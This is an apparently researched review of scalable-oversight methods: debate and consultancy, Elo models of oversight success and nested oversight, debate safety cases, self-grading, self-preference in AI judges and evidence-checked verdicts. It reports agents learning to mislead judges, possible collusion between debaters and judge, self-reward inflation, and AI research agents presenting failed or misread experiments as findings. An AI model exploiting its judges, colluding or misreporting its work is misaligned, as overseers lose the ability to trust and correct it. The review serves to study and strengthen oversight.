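The first judge was frozen after training on randomly chosen squares. As the agent in consultancy went from random to perfect play, the share of pictures the judge named correctly fell by between 3.1 and 22.8 percentage points, depending on the set of pictures. The agent was learning to pick the few combinations of squares that misled the judge. In debate, accuracy stayed within about four points of its starting level. With perfect play, debate beat consultancy on all six sets, by 4.8 to 22.9 points. But when both debaters were equally skilled, debate was never more than 2.9 points better than averaging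 the judge's opinion over random squares. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping the agent away from the misleading combinations.

The experimenters then trained judges on the squares each procedure produced, together with the correct labels. Most of debate's advantage disappeared. When the judge could see the agent's answer, consultancy reached 94.4% on the digits and the two-turn debates reached 93.3% to 94.1%. The judges had learned to believe the agent most of the time and to penalise the lies they could detect.

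The experimenters concluded that debate studies should train the judge, because the theory behind debate assumes a judge limited only by computing power. If debate beats consultancy only when the judge is untrained, it may be reducing exploitation of the judge rather than helping the judge solve harder problems. They also recommended training the judge on exactly what the procedure is supposed to produce. When they trained judges only to say whether the agent's answer was correct, the agents' accuracy fell to about 10% in ten of thirteen runs, no better than guessing among ten classes. The judges' training error kept falling, presumably because it is easy to reject answers that are nearly always wrong.

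These results come from small classifiers and pictures, where even random squares are informative. Random lines from a book would rarely contain the answer to a question about its plot, so the averaging that worked so well here could fail badly on text. The experimenters also acknowledge that a judge trained on correct labels is not realistic, because real oversight ultimately depends on human judgment. Their results are better evidence about how to test debate than about which judge a company should use.

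### How large the gap can be

Engels and colleagues model what happens as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch the other player, and a Houdini, which tries to escape detection. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. Each model gets one rating for playing Guard and another for playing Houdini, on the Elo scale used in chess. A Guard rated *E*ᴳ beats a Houdini rated *E*ᴴ with probability

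*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ᴴ − *E*ᴳ)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side an even chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven.

The next step is to relate skill at the game to general ability, *g*, for which they use a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They expect skill to be flat at first, because very weak models cannot play at all, then to rise in a straight line, and finally to level off once models play as well as the game allows:

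- *E*(*g*) = *E*₁ if *g* ≤ *g*₁
- *E*(*g*) = *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁) if *g*₁ < *g* < *g*₂
- *E*(*g*) = *E*₂ if *g* ≥ *g*₂

The slope *α* shows how much general ability helps. Oversight becomes easier as models improve if the slope is steep for Guards and shallow for Houdinis.

Engels and colleagues tested debate on 20 questions from each of four datasets, with three rounds of argument per debate. On three of the datasets, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. The researchers expected this because debate is adversarial, and a stronger model argues better for the truth as well as for the falsehood. On the fourth dataset, a set of yes-or-no questions, capability made little difference in either role.

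The same model can describe a chain in which each generation oversees the next, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. Every step must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding intermediate models narrows the gap at each step, which makes that step more likely to succeed, but it also adds steps that can fail. Suppose the final system is 500 points above the first judge in general ability and 300 points ahead in the game itself, and that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. A single step then succeeds 15% of the time. With one intermediate model, each step succeeds 43% of the time and both succeed 18% of the time. With two, each step succeeds 55% of the time, but all three succeed only 16% of the time.

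Engels and colleagues estimate that, at a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in their other three games, which involve social deduction, hidden flaws in code and a simulated escape. Elasky and colleagues cite debate's rate as the highest of the four, but this comparison makes debate look better than it is. Random players almost never win the other games, whereas a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so debate's 51.7% is barely better than chance.

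It is also an extrapolation, because the weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart and much more capable models have appeared since. The result that stronger debaters did not mislead judges more often is more encouraging, but Engels and colleagues prompted their models to argue and did not train them to win. They also assumed that the two debaters really oppose each other, and they acknowledge that advanced agents might work together to deceive the judge.

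### The judge in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate, and a model that simulates human judgment decides who wins.

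The simulated judge matters because debate is meant to replace a much larger procedure that relies on this judge. Buhl and colleagues imagine a procedure that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge assess every line of reasoning. They assume it would give mostly correct answers. It is far too large to run, so the debaters follow a single line of reasoning instead and should reach nearly the same result. If the judge is systematically wrong, the full procedure is wrong too, and a debate that matches it perfectly will still give wrong answers.

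Random errors should even out over training, so the safety case only has to show that systematic errors are limited. It must show that the people being simulated judge accurately enough and that the model simulates them closely enough. If people misjudge at most 5% of the relevant questions and the model departs from their verdicts on at most 3%, the model misjudges at most 8%. Trial debates could support the first claim, for instance by comparing human verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but good results there might not carry over to other subjects. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and they do not know what level of systematic error would be low enough.

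The simulation could also fail on questions unlike those the judge trained on, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the sketch that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published online. In reply, someone suggested keeping the questions similar after training and continuing to retrain the judge. The reader answered that the problem could arise earlier, while the debaters are still training, if they present the judge with kinds of questions or arguments that people have never considered. New human verdicts would then help only if people could judge those arguments well.

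Buhl and colleagues are most concerned that the judge might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in cooperation with the system it is judging. They have a partial answer to cooperation between the debaters. A debater that ignores its opponent's mistake gives up the reward for pointing it out, so if developers could show that neither debater was passing up large rewards, that would be evidence against the idea that they were cooperating. Nobody yet knows how to show this reliably. The argument also assumes an honest judge, because a judge that rewarded both debaters for ignoring a mistake would leave them with no reward to give up.

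Buhl and colleagues therefore propose an inability argument for the judge, meaning evidence that it could not carry out a deception even if it tried. Developers would test the judge's capacity for deception and for planning towards hidden goals. The UK AISI version adds that the judge does not need to be superhuman. In the discussion below that sketch, a co-author imagined a judge much less capable than the debaters, since it only needs to match people in a narrower field. Such a judge might be unable to manipulate its own training. Buhl and colleagues leave open whether the argument would work for more capable judges, but hope the safeguards against scheming by the debaters would also work for the judge.

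This reply gives a reason besides cost to prefer a weak judge, but it also limits how weak the judge can be. The judge must understand the disputed step well enough to predict what a careful person would say about it, yet be unable to plan a deception. That combination is easiest to imagine in a model trained for one narrow kind of judgment. A company's previous general-purpose model is less suitable because it has many of its successor's abilities, possibly including the ability to deceive.

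## The case for letting the debating agents decide, and the risks of self-grading

A weaker judge can rule only on what it understands, and the debaters usually understand the question better. If the debaters decide for themselves, the verdict isn't limited by a weaker model's ability, and the judging improves as the debaters do. Counting votes also takes almost no compute, and a model that grades its own answers needs no human labels, answer key or second model. Agents that only have to agree on an answer gain nothing by misleading each other, unlike debaters trained to win.

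Developers have tried three ways of letting models judge their own answers. The agents can revise their answers until they agree, they can vote, or a single model can score its own answers and train on the scores.

### Agreement and voting

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) traces discussion without a judge to methods published in 2023 by Du and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues. The developer still has to choose when to stop the agents and which answer to take. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) compares four rules for making these choices, using three, five or seven agents and up to five rounds. On each turn, an agent gave a short argument, an answer and its confidence on a scale from 1 to 5.

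- Early majority stops after the first round in which more than half the agents give the same answer.
- Unanimous consensus waits until every agent gives the same answer.
- Verbal confidence runs all the rounds and takes the answer with the highest average confidence.
- Stance entropy stops once the answers are concentrated enough, and takes the most common one.

Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. If *p*ᵢ is the share of agents that give answer *i*, the entropy is

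*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

which is zero when all the agents agree. The debate stops when *H* falls below *H*ₘₐₓ(1 − e^(−0.14*n*)), where *n* is the number of agents and *H*ₘₐₓ is the entropy of an even spread over all the possible answers. With four possible answers, *H*ₘₐₓ is 2. Three agents then have a threshold of 0.69, and since a two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.92, they must all agree. Seven agents have a threshold of 1.25. A 4–3 split, at 0.99, ends their debate, but a 4–2–1 split, at 1.38, does not, although a simple majority rule would accept both.

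The groups did best on multiple-choice tests. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, seven copies of the small model Qwen2.5 reached 53.8% with stance entropy, compared with 51.4% for one copy. A group of three different small models reached 51.0%, no better than its strongest member alone. On yes-or-no questions about contracts, discussion lowered accuracy from 83.4% for GPT-5-mini alone to 80.6% for three copies deciding by early majority. Bilgin and colleagues also tried GPT-5-mini as an outside judge, which helped most when the agents were weaker models. When the agents are already the most capable models, no stronger judge is available.

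Seven agents may produce up to 35 replies, so comparing them with a single answer is a lenient test. A stricter test compares them with the most common answer from many independent samples of the same model. Qian reviews several studies that made this comparison and found that discussion does not reliably do better. When a group beats a single agent, the improvement may therefore come from the voting.

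Qian's own experiment suggests a reason, which is that the agents rarely change their minds. Two or three recent models, including versions of GPT-5.6, debated 50 political and social questions, and their final choices matched their first ones in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. How much agreement they reported, however, varied with their instructions. They reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, depending on the group, when told to seek common ground, but in only 9.5% to 19.3% when told to stress-test each other's positions. A developer who stops the debate once the agents report agreement would therefore largely be measuring the effect of the prompt. These were opinion questions, though, and agents may change their answers more readily when somebody can point to an error in a calculation.

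### Training on self-assigned scores

A single model can also supply its own training reward. Yuan and colleagues published a method of this kind, called self-rewarding, in 2024. It assumes that when a model looks at an answer, its verdict is a usable guide to whether the answer is right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this assumption with Qwen3, a family of small open models, on school mathematics problems. The training loop had four steps:

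1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 problems.
2. The same model reads each answer, without an answer key, and gives it a score between 0 and 1. A score of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance.
3. A program pairs an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same problem.
4. Training makes the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

Zhou ran the loop twice and then tested the model on 1,319 new problems. A program that Zhou calls a hidden anchor compared each final answer with the answer key. The key never appeared in a prompt or affected the reward, so the model could learn to pass this check only by getting answers right.

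Averaged over three runs, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20. A developer who saw only the model's verdicts would have concluded that it could solve nearly all the problems.

Before training, the model already accepted 72% of answers, although only about 21% were right. It accepted 96% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. Training raised the share of wrong answers it accepted to 91% in the run with the smallest effect. These answers had not become longer and looked orderly, but their arithmetic was wrong. The reward caused the inflation. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones and left the rest of the loop unchanged, the inflation did not appear and accuracy rose by three percentage points.

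Llama and Gemma models from other companies also accepted more of the model's wrong answers after it was trained, so it had not simply learned a trick that worked on itself. A panel that required three model families to agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

### Why seeing the answer matters

The same Qwen model could solve 93% of these problems without seeing an answer. Zhou argues that it failed as a judge because, when shown an answer, it assessed whether the answer looked right instead of working out whether it was. Telling it to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if unsure made little difference, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2% of them, even though it could see the other answer throughout.

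If a judge works out its own answer independently and accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate, which is 7% here. If a judge accepts 71.9% of wrong answers, the answer it saw must have influenced its supposedly independent solution.

Zhou then used this stricter check as the training reward. Across three runs, the model accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But its accuracy stayed flat, so the check stopped the false progress without improving the model's answers. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of self-training that includes training on majority votes, similarly found that no method raised the success rate above 2.4% on problems the original model had never solved.

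It would be easy to read too much into the jump from 0.72 to 0.94, because Zhou deliberately held the model's accuracy down by making it answer in a fixed format with its reasoning switched off. If *a* is the share of answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers accepted and *m* the share of right answers rejected, the gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy is

gap = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am* ≤ 1 − *a*.

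A model that is usually right therefore has little room to deceive itself. Zhou's results follow this pattern:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning off | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 8B model, reasoning off | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 4B model, reasoning on | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 4B model, questions about common misconceptions | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

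The inflation also does not always appear where accuracy is low. With Google's Gemma 3 12B in both roles, it appeared in three of five runs.

But scalable oversight is for questions that models often get wrong, and on those questions the gap can appear without any artificial handicap. A small Qwen model that reasoned normally solved 30% of the programming problems it was given but judged that it had solved far more. When Zhou let it choose what it judged the best of 16 attempts at each problem, the gap between its approval and the real test results grew from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Having the judge write its own solution first helps least on the questions where self-grading is most dangerous. It made this small model a slightly worse judge, because the model's solutions were mostly wrong, but it helped larger models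 that could solve more of the problems.

Zhou's loop has no critic, so it is closer to consultancy than to debate. A second agent with an incentive to expose the arithmetic error might have prevented much of the inflation, but only if someone other than the answering model judged the criticism.

### Shared mistakes and favouritism

A model can misjudge its own work simply because it lacks the knowledge to spot its mistakes. The research group Epoch AI gives an example in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If it had graded its own report, it would probably have approved this finding for the same reason it wrote it.

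*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measured how well models spot such errors in code, using correct and incorrect programs that had all passed a flawed set of checks. Given one correct and one incorrect program that it had written, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would rate the correct one higher about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For programs written by a much smaller model, the figure was 89%. The two sets of programs differed, and the smaller model's mistakes may have been easier to see, so the comparison does not prove that authorship made the difference.

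Self-preference, a separate problem, is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good or better work by others. It is hard to measure because a strong model's output often is better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the apparent bias is deserved. If a model wins 80% of comparisons on merit, it should choose itself 80% of the time. They therefore looked only at cases in which the judge's own answer was objectively worse. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead takes the score a judge gives its own responses and subtracts the score that independent reference judges give them.

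Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a test. For each judge they calculated

ratio = (share of its own failures that it passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes).

The ratio is 2 for a judge that wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 5% of other models', and 1 for a judge that is equally lenient with all models. On code, GPT-5 had the highest ratio of the twelve judges, about 20. It was also the most accurate, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so a judge can have a high ratio and still make few errors overall. On the instruction-following tasks, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

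One innocent explanation is that a strong model's failures are subtler and would fool any judge. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard all twelve judges found them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero in the easiest. The study also covered answers to medical questions, where the criteria are partly subjective and the reference was a vote among five models. GPT-5 scored its own answers about four points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would explain, and the smallest Gemma model scored its own nearly eleven points higher. The Llama models showed no such bias.

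Self-preference was strongest when judges had to choose between two complete answers, as judges do in many debates. Pombal and colleagues suggest that comparing answers directly makes it easier for a model to identify its own.

### How much survives a control

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most measurements of self-preference still don't account for confusion. A model that got a question wrong probably finds it hard to judge too, and may choose its own wrong answer for that reason. They tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge is merely confused, it should choose the replacement just as often.

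On a general knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5% of being the better answer. As a control, it also judged another model's wrong answers in their place, and the average was only 0.3 points lower, so it showed hardly any favouritism. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4%, 23.3 points more than it gave the replacements. Over 37,448 comparisons with 16 models, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control.

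The control may also resolve a disagreement about whether larger models show less self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* reports that they do. Roytburg and colleagues reused its data and found that, as Qwen2.5 models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the probability they assigned to their own inferior answers fell from 49.8% to 22.3%. But the amount by which it exceeded the control rose from about zero to 11.9 percentage points. The larger models made fewer mistakes as judges, but a larger share of their remaining mistakes favoured their own answers.

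The models in that study are mostly from 2024 or earlier, and results for newer ones are mixed. GPT-5 showed a strong effect on code in tests by Pombal and colleagues, but the evidence from judges of AI agents is weaker. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) made 14 comparisons of how judges treated AI agents from their own and other model families. Three showed a nominally significant difference, which is consistent with a modest effect or none.

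### Reviewing one's own verdict

The most direct counter-evidence comes from Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. They had judges choose between two answers, then look for bias in their own choice and decide again. The tests covered three models and seven biases, such as favouring longer answers or answers with fabricated citations. The second look improved results in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias.

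A model might endorse a decision because it takes the decision to be its own. Yin and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing only whether the prompt attributed the earlier verdict to the model itself or to an external model. With 500 examples of each bias, the results under the two labels differed by at most 0.8 percentage points. The largest difference was for order bias, where the model gave the same verdict after the two answers swapped places 91.2% of the time with the "own" label and 92.0% with the "external" label.

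This is good evidence that telling a model a verdict is its own does not make the model defend it, so a developer need not hide the source of a verdict before asking for a review. But the experiment does not contradict the other findings on self-preference, because the reviewing model had none of its own writing to recognise. Claude had not written the answers being compared, and the reviewing model saw the judge's choice but not its reasoning. Claude also produced the verdict under both labels, so any blind spot that led to it was present in both reviews.

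One of the seven biases illustrates such a blind spot. When wrong answers came with invented academic citations, Claude initially made 106 mistakes. It corrected 28 of them when it reviewed its verdicts, while a warning about citations before the first verdict prevented 62. In a typical failed review, the model recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased. As in Zhou's experiment, the precaution worked better when it came before the model had formed a judgment.

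### Tools in which models fill every role

In an automated safety test, one model can write the test, another take it and a third mark it. Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, works this way. A researcher writes a short instruction about a behaviour to look for, such as flattery or deception. An auditor model then invents a situation and plays the user and any software tools in it, while the target model responds. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try something else. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on a list of criteria. The first release came with 111 instructions, and the current version, documented in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, has more than 170.

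Anthropic's main precaution is to keep the roles separate. It has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and says that a separate auditor runs the scenarios and another model scores them. Petri's makers also treat the scores as a guide for human reviewers. They found that absolute scores were unstable but comparisons between models remained informative, according to *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026).

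Other researchers often use one model for two of the roles. *Distill to Detect* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 as both auditor and judge, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. In *Inoculation Adapters*, the combined auditor and judge only helped select the most revealing prompts. The researchers then gave the same prompts to every target and scored the responses separately, which reduces the effect of any generosity in how the auditor grades its own scenarios.

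*When No Benchmark Exists* tested using one model as both auditor and judge. Petri's score for "concerning" behaviour still depended mainly on the target model, and it separated ordinary models from versions without their safety training almost perfectly. That difference is large, and subtler ones may be harder to detect.

Letting a model judge its own work is riskier. A model that favours itself raises only its own score, which can change a ranking in a way that equal leniency towards every model would not. For this reason, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which checks whether models reach correct answers to science questions by legitimate reasoning, doesn't let any model audit its own work. Its auditor still made mistakes. One model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, and the auditor, a different model, accepted the claim. A human expert did the arithmetic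 and found that the number was 23 × 23 × 1,867.

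## Letting checked evidence limit what the judge may decide

A program could have settled in a fraction of a second the question that the auditor got wrong when it took 987,643 for a prime number. A developer could require such a program to run before accepting any verdict on a question of this kind. Several recent systems apply this idea more widely. The judge still compares the arguments, but its verdict is accepted only when a program or a person has checked the evidence behind it.

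A judge's authority matters as much as its accuracy. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) points out that a mediocre judge does little harm if it can only break ties between acceptable answers, but a lot if it can overrule a correct majority. Suppose the majority answer is right on 80 of 100 questions. A judge with full authority overturns a tenth of the right answers and corrects two fifths of the wrong ones, so it loses eight right answers and gains eight. Now suppose a program protects every majority answer that the evidence supports, which covers 70 of the 80 right answers and 5 of the 20 wrong ones. The same judge can then act on only 10 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so it loses one and gains six. This restriction helps only if right answers pass the evidence check at a higher rate than wrong ones. If the evidence seemed to support three quarters of both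 the right and the wrong answers, the judge would lose two and gain two, which is no better overall than giving it full authority.

Some debate systems restrict the judge without checking any evidence. *When Debate Helps* (2026) consults a judge only when the agents' final votes tie, and *Tool-MAD* (2026), a fact-checking system, does so only when the agents still disagree in the last round. The judge therefore can't overturn a consensus, whether it is correct or wrong. *Tool-MAD* also gives the judge scores for how faithfully each agent used its sources, but the judge may rule against them.

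### Matching quotations against a source

The best-known early example is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024). Two debaters read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see and argued for different answers to a question about it. When a debater quoted the story, a program searched the text for the quotation and marked it as verified or unverified. Judges had instructions to trust only verified quotations, but the AI judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

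Instructions only weakly limit a judge. In their debate-training experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the judge to reject any solution that relied on an advanced outside theorem without proving it, and warned that Alice might cite nonexistent results. But the judge had no search tool and decided for itself which theorems counted as advanced.

*LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026), a system for questions about Bangladesh's labour law, enforces the limit in software. One agent argues for the worker and another for the employer. Neither can search the law, and both can cite only passages that other agents have placed in a shared record. A program removes any claim whose quotation does not match the cited passage word for word, ignoring spacing. When the advocates could search for themselves, 6.4% of their claims lacked support, compared with 1.2% under the restriction.

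LabourCrew also gives each claim a trust score:

trust = 0.35 × *v* + 0.25 × *f* + 0.20 × *p* + 0.20 × *c*.

Here *v* is the share of cited passages that exist in the record, *f* the share of quotations that match, *p* a score for how the system retrieved the passages, and *c* the advocate's own confidence. The developers used labelled examples to set the passing score so that the expected rate of false acceptances would be at most 10%. The measured rate was 8.1%, compared with 14.7% when a language model made the decision directly. The 10% limit holds only if later questions resemble the labelled examples. If no claim passes the checks, the system marks its answer as degraded instead of presenting it as a grounded opinion.

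Deciding whether a passage supports a claim takes judgment, so a program that only matches words can't do it. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), which answers financial questions, uses a language model instead. If the model finds that the evidence does not support a draft claim, the system tries to repair the claim once and then labels it "insufficient evidence". This check is stricter than word matching, but it can fail in the same ways as any other AI judge.

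### Running a calculation or program

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) illustrates the case for running code instead of only reading it. An earlier study had trained a small Qwen model to write Python, using a stronger model's verdicts as the reward. When Fetanat used the trained model to generate 128 new answers to each of 421 problems, 66.9% of them were not valid Python, usually because of an extra closing bracket. The stronger model, which read the code without running it, approved 60.56% of these invalid answers. It is unknown why the trained model wrote so many of them, and a version trained on real test results produced almost as many.

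| Requirement for success | Original model | Model trained on the judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 97.15% | 96.44% |
| Judge approves and the code is valid Python | 97.15% | 66.51% |
| Code passes the tests | 44.18% | 28.27% |

The figures are the share of problems on which at least one of the 128 answers succeeded. The damaged model looks almost as good as the original when only the judge's verdicts are used. The syntax check exposes the damage without tests or running the code, but it cannot show that a program with valid syntax is correct.

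The tests can also be wrong. For 257 of the problems, the question left out the function name that the tests used, so a correct program failed if it gave the function a different name. When Fetanat gave the original model the names in a separate run, its success rate on these problems rose from 12.45% to 79.38%. A developer who let these tests overrule the judge would have rejected many correct programs.

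Debaters can supply such checks themselves. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes debaters who back factual claims with scientific papers or with code that a human judge can run. This gives the judge evidence beyond the debaters' word, which is useful because judges may treat a critic's words as testimony, as Elasky and colleagues found.

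### Keeping a record that an outsider can audit

Many claims are too broad for one quotation or calculation to settle. An alternative is to record how the system reached its conclusion so that someone else can check the steps. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of The AI Scientist, an automated research system that reported more efficient training although its own experiment had used 23% more computation and taken 18% longer. Its logs recorded which code had run but not why the system treated the result as an improvement, and outside evaluators spent hours working out what had happened.

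Rasheed and colleagues propose linking every claim to its sources through the reasoning in between, and marking whether each link supports or contradicts the claim. This resembles the argument graphs from which some systems compute a verdict. They suggest four measures of how easy a report is to audit:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to a source.
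- Provenance soundness is the share of citations in which the source really supports the claim.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim.

Coverage and soundness can differ a great deal. If a reader can trace nine of a report's ten claims but only six of its twelve citations support the claims they are attached to, coverage is 0.9 and soundness is 0.5. Rasheed and colleagues argue that checking a report must take far less effort than producing it, since otherwise the auditor might as well redo the research. Their paper is a proposal and does not test whether such records lead to better verdicts.

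A simpler version checks only that the work took place. According to *Agon* (2026), a system called EviBound accepts a claim about an experiment only if the recorded run exists, has finished and has produced the required files. This catches invented experiments. But The AI Scientist's efficiency claim could pass, because the experiment did run and only its interpretation was wrong.

In *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues propose keeping each debate's full transcript, each piece of evidence with its source, and the verdict with the judge's reasons. An auditor could then look for patterns across many debates, such as a judge giving too much weight to whatever came first.

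Recorded reasons can also expose a mistake in a single verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that assessed the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge found the right passage and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. An accuracy score would have shown that the verdict was wrong, but not that the reasoning had reached the right conclusion.

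### The evidence-locked rule

Zhang and colleagues turn the idea into an exact rule for choosing between answers. Their example is a question about the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 football World Cup. A model reasons that Qatar hosted the tournament and that Qatar's capital is Dubai, and therefore answers Dubai. A judge that gives one score for overall quality may rate this highly because the answer follows from the reasoning and the text reads well. Any reference work would show that the capital is Doha.

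The rule requires an evidence certificate, which for questions answered from documents is a simple text search. For an answer *a* and retrieved evidence *E*,

*c*(*a*, *E*) = 1 if *a* is not empty and appears word for word in *E*, and 0 otherwise.

The system then considers three answers. One is the majority answer among several candidates, another is the judge's choice, and the third is a "repair", a new answer that a model derives and checks separately. It chooses between them in a fixed order:

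1. If the majority answer has a certificate, it stands.
2. If it has none but the judge's choice has one, the judge's choice replaces it.
3. If neither has a certificate but the repair does, the repair replaces it.
4. If none of them has a certificate, the majority answer stands.

Suppose most candidates say Doha and the evidence contains the word "Doha". The judge cannot overrule the majority, even if it strongly prefers the argument for Dubai. If most candidates say Dubai and the evidence mentions only Doha, the judge can correct them. But if the evidence also mentions Dubai, perhaps because some fans stayed there, the wrong majority answer has a certificate and the judge cannot replace it. This happens because the search checks only whether a word appears in the evidence, not whether it answers the question.

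Arithmetic questions have no documents to search, so a model recomputes the answer with a consistency check. The system uses that result if it can parse it, and otherwise uses the majority answer.

Zhang and colleagues compared the rule with three other ways of choosing from the same candidates. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

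| Method | 500 arithmetic questions | 300 retrieval questions | 30 further retrieval questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 55.4 | 15.33 | 13.3 |
| Majority vote | 55.8 | 15.33 | 20.0 |
| Unconstrained judge | 56.8 | 15.67 | 10.0 |
| Evidence-locked rule | 58.2 | 17.33 | 26.7 |

The rule came first on all three sets, but most of the differences are uncertain. It beat the unconstrained judge by seven arithmetic questions (*p* = 0.14) and five retrieval questions (*p* = 0.063), where *p* is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Its lead over majority vote is clearer, at 12 arithmetic questions (*p* = 0.036) and six retrieval questions (*p* = 0.031), though neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

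The researchers fixed the rule and then tested it on the 30 further questions. The unconstrained judge scored 10 percentage points below majority vote on these, a gap of three questions. A gap of three cannot give a *p* below 0.25 in the researchers' paired test. The rule beat majority vote by two questions (*p* = 0.5).

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from limiting the judge. The arithmetic rule does not use the judge's preference, so that result mainly shows the value of recomputing the answer. On the 30 further questions, the system kept the majority answer 22 times, took the judge's choice four times and used a repair four times. It never replaced a right majority answer with a wrong one, but half of its changes were repairs, which the other methods could not use. A fairer test would give the unconstrained judge the repair as an extra candidate.

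Zhang and colleagues also tried to use evidence in training. They scored each reasoning step on seven qualities, including logic and factual support, and capped the overall score if either of those two was too low. A model trained on this reward did no better than one trained the ordinary way. The rule is a promising way to choose an answer for a user, but no evidence yet shows that it would work as a reward for debaters.

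### When a check gives the wrong result

Exact matching rejects accurate paraphrases. If a source contains "1.5 million" and the answer is "1,500,000", a text search finds no support. Zhang and colleagues accept these false rejections, and their rule limits the effect by falling back on the majority answer.

Other systems withhold the verdict instead. The fact-checker that Pavlíček and colleagues studied changes a verdict to "not enough information" if the verdict fails any of four rules. One rule requires the judge to have marked at least one passage as supporting the verdict. Across 293 claims, the rules changed 24 verdicts: ten went from right to wrong, five went from wrong to right, and nine were wrong before and after. On a set of 100 real-world claims, right verdicts fell from 71 to 65.

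One rule, which required extra proof when a claim seemed to report what somebody had said, caused most of the harm. It withheld ten verdicts, seven of them right. The word "declared" triggered it in a claim about when a county's first coronavirus case "had been declared", and in another claim the program treated the noun "states" as a verb. The rules' effect also depended on the judge. When ten models judged the same evidence under the other three rules, the outcome ranged from four more right verdicts to fifteen fewer, so a developer would have to retest the rules after replacing the judge.

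An accurate quotation can also mislead. In law, a section may state a rule, and a later clause, called a proviso, may restrict it. Someone who then quotes only the rule misrepresents the law. LabourCrew links each proviso to its section for this reason, but Faria and colleagues acknowledge that a well-cited claim can still be wrong.

In *Beyond Risk Cues*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in debates about whether online videos are scams. A program checks that every quotation appears in the source and that every cited video frame exists. In one debate, the defence cited the video's title, "Is Bitconnect a scam?", to argue that the video was an investigation. The prosecution pointed out that the description invited viewers to join the scheme through the speaker's own link. All 12 citations in the debate passed the check, but the judge still had to decide what they meant.

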